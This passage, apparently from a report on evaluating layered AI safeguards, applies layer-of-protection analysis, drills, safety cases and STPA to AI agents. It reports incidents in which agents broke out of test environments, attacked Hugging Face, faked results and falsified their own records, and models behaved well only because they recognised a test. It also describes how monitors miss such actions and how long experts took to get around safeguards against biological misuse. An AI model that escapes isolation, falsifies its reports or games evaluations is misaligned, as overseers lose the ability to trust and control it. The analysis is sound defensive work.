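| Anthropic's malicious package | Isolation, missing from the start | PyPI's checks, then Anthropic's review | About an hour at PyPI | Package removed | Code ran on 15 systems; credentials stolen |
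| Medicare portal, 18 June | — | OpenAI | Six to eleven weeks | Government told on 10 September | — |
| Malicious code in the UK tests | — | The project's maintainer | — | Code rejected | None from the rejected code |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Internet restrictions | — | — | Run stopped | — |

Prevention failed in most of these cases, which is unsurprising because a case where it worked would seldom have become an incident. The delays before detection are more informative, ranging from an hour to about three months. The shortest was at a registry that checks packages automatically, regardless of who uploads them, and the longest was in tests whose operators believed there was nothing to detect.

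### What the cases cannot show

Nobody can calculate a safeguard's reliability from a list of its failures. Suppose one barrier stops 990 of 1,000 attempts and another stops none of ten. Each would produce ten incidents. OpenAI's network controls and Hugging Face's permission limits may have stopped many attempts that nobody recorded or reported.

Breaches can also go unnoticed. Two of the victims in Anthropic's tests had noticed nothing, and if the company had not searched its records, the public count for those tests would still be zero. Anthropic reported that, of the 141,006 runs it reviewed in which a model could have reached the internet, six led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. This rate is more useful than a list of incidents, but it depends on how many of those runs really had internet access and on whether Anthropic found every breach.

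OpenAI and Anthropic had also removed some of their normal safeguards and asked their models to hack, so the rate at which the models broke into other systems is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do so. Both companies say that the safeguards in their products would have blocked or flagged the behaviour. This is plausible, but the companies are judging their own safeguards.

It is also unclear how typical these cases are of the industry. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.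 That makes it hard to treat the Hugging Face incident as a freak event, but the list doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because it doesn't count the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies responsible. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail, and a company that publishes little would look safer in a table like the one above. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but they had only six days on its premises. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not include whether the safeguards had been effective. They acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. A commenter on the LessWrong version wants neutral investigators to have the same access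 and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues also had a common-cause weakness. The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One analysis failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

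The accounts have changed since July. Hugging Face could not say at first whether the attack had affected customers, and later narrowed the loss to the five datasets. Dubach tracks other edits in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, including one that softened a claim about stolen answer keys. He also records OpenAI's later statements that Astra was not involved and that the incidents at the UK institute and Irregular were separate. OpenAI's technical report adds that one of the models in the break-in of 19 July came from the same family as Astra but had different later training. The report does not settle whether the two models shared the tendencies behind the break-in.

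## How layered designs are evaluated

Companies don't want to wait for enough disasters to measure how often their safeguards fail. Chemical engineers have the same problem because a major explosion at any one plant is rare, so they estimate its frequency from smaller events they can count, such as stuck valves and alarms that fail a routine test.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is a common method in the chemical industry. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), set it out in a 2001 book, and AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* notes that its popularity has grown since.

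The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, for example a stuck valve and a burst tank. She estimates how often the cause occurs, which is the frequency of the starting event, f₀. For each layer, she estimates the probability that it fails when needed, called its probability of failure on demand, or PFD. The frequency of the consequence is then

f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ.

If f is higher than the company will tolerate, the company improves a layer or adds one. AIChE's *LOPA* describes the estimates as correct only to an order of magnitude, meaning the nearest power of ten.

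The formula is the product rule multiplied by a frequency, so it holds only if the layers fail independently. Analysts therefore have to decide which safeguards can count as layers. AIChE lists seven attributes that a layer needs, and the table applies them to the database company's backup.

| Attribute | What the company would have to show about its backup |
|---|---|
| Independence | Neither the wrong deletion nor the failure of another layer can damage the copies |
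| Functionality | Restoring works under real conditions, with a full-sized database on a busy day |
| Integrity | The design can achieve the claimed failure probability |
| Reliability | The backup keeps working from one test to the next |
| Auditability | Staff can check the claimed failure probability through records and regular tests |
| Access security | Only named people can change the backup or switch it off |
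| Management of change | Staff review the backup whenever the database or the agent changes |

GE's *LOPA Workflow*, the documentation for a commercial analysis tool, gives a shorter list from the industrial standard IEC 61511. One item on the list is specificity, which means a layer counts only against a particular event. The backup protects against deletion, so it gets no credit in an analysis of leaks.

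Other rules keep analysts from being too optimistic. By convention, they do not count a safeguard as a layer if it fails more than one time in ten. If two safeguards share a part whose failure would disable both, a cautious analyst counts only one of them.

### The database agent in numbers

Suppose the company's agent attempts ten wrong deletions a year. The employee at the approval gate misses 20 per cent of them. During the one-day delay before erasure, monitoring misses 5 per cent of those she approved. Restoring from the backup fails 1 per cent of the time.

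| Stage | Probability of failure | Wrong deletions a year that get past |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's attempts | – | 10 |
| Approval | 0.2 | 2 |
| Monitoring during the delay | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Restoration from backup | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The company should expect 0.001 lasting losses a year, or one in a thousand years. This estimate holds only if the monitor's 5 per cent is its miss rate on deletions that an employee has already approved, not on easy examples. The rate must also count alarms that someone answers too late as misses. The Sandia method for guarded sites calculates these late responses separately.

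Now suppose that in 10 per cent of cases the agent has credentials that reach both the hidden records and the backup, and its command erases them together. PocketOS lost its database and backups in much this way. In those cases the approval gate is the only safeguard against a lasting loss. The employee approves two wrong deletions a year, so an average of 0.2 a year are unrecoverable for this reason, and the others add only 0.0009. The total is about one lasting loss every five years, 200 times the first estimate.

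Almost all of this risk comes from the shared credentials, just as most of the risk in the beta-factor model comes from the shared cause. Making the backup ten times more reliable would lower the total only from 0.2009 to 0.2001, while halving the number of cases in which the agent has the credentials would nearly halve it.

An analyst who followed the usual conventions would give the approval gate no credit, because it fails more than one time in ten, and would round the monitor's 5 per cent up to 10 per cent. If she overlooked the shared credentials, she would estimate 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 lasting losses a year, which is ten times the first estimate but still twenty times too low.

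The starting frequency is uncertain too. Ten attempts a year might be a fair average for one version of the agent doing one job, but that figure no longer applies if the company gives the agent ten times as much work or replaces the model behind it. The calculation is even less useful against an attacker, who can choose when to act and which cases to send to each layer.

### Testing one layer and testing the whole chain

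If a safeguard passes N tests without failing, its failure probability is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. The company would need 300 successful restorations to support its claim that only one in a hundred fails. At one a week, this would take almost six years. Showing that the monitor misses at most 5 per cent would take about 60 tests.

The probability that a wrong deletion gets past every layer is supposed to be 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Confirming this directly would take about 30,000 wrong deletions without a lasting loss. Testing each layer separately takes far fewer trials, but the company then has to multiply the results, which assumes that the layers fail independently.

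A whole-chain test is much better at disproving that assumption. With the shared credentials, one wrong deletion in 50 causes a lasting loss. If the company sent 150 wrong deletions through the whole chain, it would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one lasting loss. This works only if the test agent has the same credentials as the live one, because setting up a clean test account removes the fault that the test should find.

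The company also learns little about the last layers from whole-chain tests. Out of 100 wrong deletions, the employee stops 80, the monitor stops 19 and only one reaches the backup. The backup could have stopped working months earlier without anyone noticing. Some tests should therefore start partway along the chain, as if the earlier layers had already failed.

Testing a layer by itself can also give a wrong idea of how serious its faults are. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an OpenAI product that lets a model operate a computer. It found two flaws in the product's conventional software and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI then combined the flaws with a weakness in the AI agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. Finding the combination required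 an understanding of both kinds of weakness.

When a test finds that a layer is weak, the company still has to learn why. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can make up for a reviewer's ordinary mistakes but not for a lack of understanding. A second reviewer can help if the first is tired, but not if both see the same misleading information.

Testers should also use the model that the safeguards have to contain, because a barrier that held against an earlier model may not hold against a newer one. OpenAI now recommends testing its isolated environments with versions of a model saved during the training run. The company used break-out tests before it resumed training in October, and teams of its strongest models now attempt them continuously, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

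### How long an expert needs

A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful once the designers have seen it. Skilled testers change their approach according to how the safeguard responds. For safeguards meant to stop people from misusing a model, evaluators can record how many hours experts need to find a general way around them. This measure treats the safeguard as a delay, like the inner door in the sabotage example.

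In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported how long its experts took to get round the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, an increase of about forty times. However, the institute had still found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested.

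The number of hours needed to defeat a safeguard depends on who does the work. An expert who has defeated a dozen similar systems will be faster than a newcomer, and attackers may soon leave much of the search to AI agents. The hours measured for one subject are a poor guide to another, because developers protect some subjects more heavily. The measure also covers only the first person to succeed, and if that person publishes the method, everyone else will need only minutes.

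Seven hours of undisturbed testing may also understate the protection, because on a live service the developer can notice repeated attempts and close the account. Evaluators can leave out account bans and measure only the filters, but to include bans they have to make an assumption about how easily a banned user can open another account.

### Drills

A drill should time the whole response to an incident, because detection is only the first part. The company stages a harmless version of an incident and records when someone detects it, when the agent stops and when the data are restored. Some drills should take place without warning, at night or on a weekend.

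An OpenAI training run in September 2026 shows why testing only detection can mislead. A model found a way to reach the internet, the company's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A drill could have revealed both the failed automatic stop and the staff's confusion beforehand.

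Under OpenAI's later guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. This would help when the person on call is asleep, but it might not have helped in September, when someone acknowledged the alert and the run continued anyway.

Control Room, OpenAI's later service for stopping research tasks, shortens only the last step, which is stopping the task. Its 35 seconds do not include the time needed to detect the problem or decide what to do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying program may keep running after the stop, although it can get no more output from the model. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the service.

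A replay takes fewer resources than a drill. OpenAI tested its new monitors on the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point when the agents first left their isolated environment. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

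A recording cannot show whether staff would have acted on the alert, and in June they had let the same series of tests continue after an alarm.

Diario TI also reports that the monitors for this kind of behaviour were not active in those tests. Even an excellent monitor cannot catch actions it does not cover. If the database company's monitor covers only 90 per cent of the agent's deletions, its overall failure probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, nearly three times the original 0.05. Any evaluation therefore needs to check where each safeguard is switched on.

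Restoration drills matter because a backup can stop working without any visible sign. Suppose a layer breaks λ times a year on average and staff test it every T years, repairing it at once if it has failed. For frequent tests, the proportion of time for which it is out of action is about

λ × T / 2.

A backup that breaks once in four years and is tested monthly is broken about 1 per cent of the time, which matches the company's figure. If it were tested yearly, it would be broken about 12 per cent of the time, and the expected lasting losses would rise from 0.001 to about 0.012 a year. The database company's 1 per cent figure therefore holds only while it keeps testing monthly.

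### What false alarms cost

A safeguard that blocks everything never misses a harmful action, so evaluators have to report false alarms as well as misses. OpenAI has not published how many times Control Room has stopped a task or how many of those stops were mistakes.

The approval gate takes up the employee's time even when it works. If the agent sends 2,000 deletions a year through it and the employee spends a minute on each, the reviews take about 33 hours a year. If the other layers are independent, removing the gate would raise the expected lasting losses from 0.001 to 0.005 a year, so the company spends more than 8,000 hours on review for each lasting loss the gate prevents. With the shared credentials, removing the gate would raise the expected losses from 0.2 to 1 a year, so the company spends only about 41 hours for each loss prevented.

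So the gate is valuable mainly because of a fault elsewhere. If the company takes away the credentials, it can probably require approval only for the largest deletions, though the employee also prevents temporary losses, which do harm too.

OpenAI lowers the cost of checking by arranging its monitors in stages, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. It has tuned the cheap first stage to catch as much as possible, which produces many false alarms that later stages filter out. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends the later stages a random 5 per cent of the activity that the first stage did not flag, because the company is still finding out whether the first stage detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

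That sample can be used to estimate how many problems the first stage missed. If the later stages find ten real problems in the random 5 per cent, the first stage has probably missed about 200 in all. However, the method counts only problems that the later stages can recognise, so it would not reveal a weakness common to every stage.

Other drawbacks are harder to measure. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI said stricter security in its research environments caused significant costs and delays. A company that measures only the harm its safeguards prevent will keep adding safeguards until its employees start to work around them.

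### Safety cases

After the tests and drills, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. In several hazardous industries, the operator has to write a safety case arguing that they are. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

A case for the database agent might begin with the claim that the agent will cause a lasting loss of customer records less than once in a hundred years. That claim rests on smaller claims about how often the agent errs, how well each layer works and whether the layers are independent. Test results, records of drills and a list of the agent's credentials support these smaller claims. The case also states its limits, for example that it applies to one model, one database and no more than 2,000 deletions a year.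 A reader who doubts the conclusion can find the step she disagrees with.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. For safeguards against misuse, AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* breaks the work into five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, against whom and under which assumptions.
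2. It lists the safeguards, including those that keep them effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence, and outsiders produce or check some of it.
4. It plans regular reassessments.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why.

Stating the requirement first prevents a developer from testing its safeguards and then choosing a requirement they already meet. The institute also recommends letting outsiders criticise the written justification. Its principles do not cover protection against model theft, so a developer has to argue separately that nobody will steal a copy and run it without most of the safeguards.

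Joshua Clymer and colleagues work through a full example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A hypothetical developer has experts attack its safeguards and measures the effort they need. Because testing everything at once is often impractical, the developer tests the parts separately and combines the results into an estimate of how much the safeguards slow attackers down. The developer then puts this estimate into an "uplift model" to calculate how much the safeguards reduce real misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats this last step as Clymer and colleagues' main contribution.

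A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how making safeguards slower to bypass can reduce expected harm. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a model, and one in a hundred of those who get past its safeguards causes serious harm. If getting past them takes ten minutes, all 100 succeed, and the developer should expect one serious harm a year. If it takes seven hours and only ten people persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year.

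But once someone publishes a working method, the other 90 need only minutes. If this happens once a year and the developer closes the gap within two weeks, the expected harm is about 0.13 a year. If closing the gap takes six months, the expected harm rises to 0.55 a year, and most of the benefit of the seven hours is lost. The example case therefore requires the developer to keep measuring risk after release, for instance by rewarding people who report weaknesses. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer has to improve the safeguards or change how it offers the model.

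The hours of expert work are the best-measured part of this argument. Estimates of how many people would try, and how soon they would give up, are much less certain because few such people would answer a survey. A developer could choose these inputs to reach the conclusion it wants, so outsiders need to see them.

### Safety cases before training

Clymer and colleagues dealt with models that a company offers to users, but the July attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run with their most capable models. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which the company called an aspiration. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear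 power is hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what such a document should cover. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating during training, keep it away from the internet, monitor it live, and store its records so that nobody can alter them. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this would block the run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

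According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and each of them could veto the run. Managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Separate vetoes are a form of layering, but the reviewers all read the same document and work for the same company, so they may well overlook the same mistake.

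OpenAI's practice is hard to judge from outside. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company already wrote safety cases before runs that it expected to increase capability significantly, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November every research task involving AI agents needed an approved safety case. A full safety case of the kind used in the nuclear industry can take many people months, so OpenAI presumably also uses the term for much shorter documents.

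Around the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every developer should demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reports that they did not specify who would enforce this. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture some kinds of improvement. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published.

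### When two arguments share a flaw

A safety case often supports its main claim with more than one line of argument, which engineers call legs. The database company might argue from its tests that the safeguards catch wrong deletions, and from its records that no customer has lost data in the past year. If one leg turns out to be wrong, the other may still support the claim.

Suppose each leg has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the legs are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. But both rely on a log that is supposed to record every deletion. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the log leaves some out, which would invalidate both legs. If each leg's 10 per cent already includes this risk, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3 per cent. With a third leg based on the same log, the chance that all three are wrong would still be at least 5 per cent.

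In 2007 Bev Littlewood and David Wright examined such arguments with a probability model. In one plausible example, a second leg cut the doubt about a claim to a third. They also found cases in which a second leg that fully supported the claim reduced confidence in it. This can happen because a very long test without a single failure may mean either that the system is excellent or that the program meant to recognise failures is broken.

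AI systems can create shared flaws of their own. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, expert testing, drills and break-out exercises may all give reassuring results for the same wrong reason. Arguments that depend on a model's own record of its work have a similar weakness, because the model can falsify that record, as OpenAI's agents did with some of theirs in July. Storage that prevents later changes does not help if the agent's original account was false. A leg of the argument based on network traffic, which the agent does not record itself, would be more independent.

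### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who helped test whether separately written programs fail independently, objects to counting barriers for a more basic reason. She argues that many accidents happen even though every part works as specified, because of how the parts affect each other. A list of failure probabilities leaves out these interactions.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect contact with the ground. They probably also gave a brief signal when the legs unfolded high above the surface, so the software registered a landing and switched off the engines. Such a signal is normal for sensors of that kind, and the software ran as written.

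The database company could have a similar accident. Suppose privacy rules require it to remove former customers from its backups, so a program erases a record from every copy as soon as an employee confirms its deletion. If the employee confirms a wrong deletion and the monitor misses the mistake, the program erases the records from the backups, and the data are lost when the hidden records expire a day later. The rest of the system worked as specified, but the backups could not protect against deletions that someone had confirmed.

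LOPA would not reveal this by itself, because analysts generally use it after another team has already identified the dangerous scenario. Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a way of finding such scenarios. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then go through every command in the diagram and ask how it could be dangerous:

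- Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
- Someone gives it when it is harmful.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The third of these possibilities is the problem with the command that cleans the backups, and the company can solve it by waiting thirty days before cleaning them. The same questions apply to commands from the safeguards. If the monitor suspends the agent halfway through merging two accounts, the customer may end up with neither account.

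Bloomfield and Rushby agree that unexpected interactions cause many of the worst failures in complex systems. They blame a tendency to draw the system's boundary too narrowly, around the machine and its direct users. They cite a study that applied STPA to two AI systems, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for face recognition in criminal justice. In both, the study found previously unrecognised hazards arising from the organisations and people around the software. But they add that current AI components are so unreliable that ordinary component failures also deserve a great deal of attention.

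STPA gives no probabilities, so a company can't use it to decide whether to spend its next month on the backup or the monitor. Its results also depend on how well the analysts understand the system, and they cannot prove that they have found every scenario. The methods work best when analysts use STPA to find the scenarios and then LOPA to compare them.

### What the law asks developers to show

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, such as helping people build weapons. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties, and developers can try to show compliance by other means.

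A developer that signs the code must write a safety framework, as well as a report on each model before putting it on the market. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This comes close to a safety case. The code also calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attack and, with some exceptions, independent external evaluation. Developers must report serious incidents, and they have two days to report the most urgent kind, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

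California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers of the most capable models must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar disclosures and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

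None of the three sets a maximum failure probability. A developer could probably satisfy the Californian law by describing five safeguards without measuring how often they fail together, as long as it kept the commitments in its framework. The European code requires a detailed justification, which gives a regulator more reason to ask about joint failures.

Internal use is another weak point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets the Californian law and the European code. Its procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model evading oversight. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But these summaries are not public, and one every three months would have come too late for an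 attack that lasted a few days.
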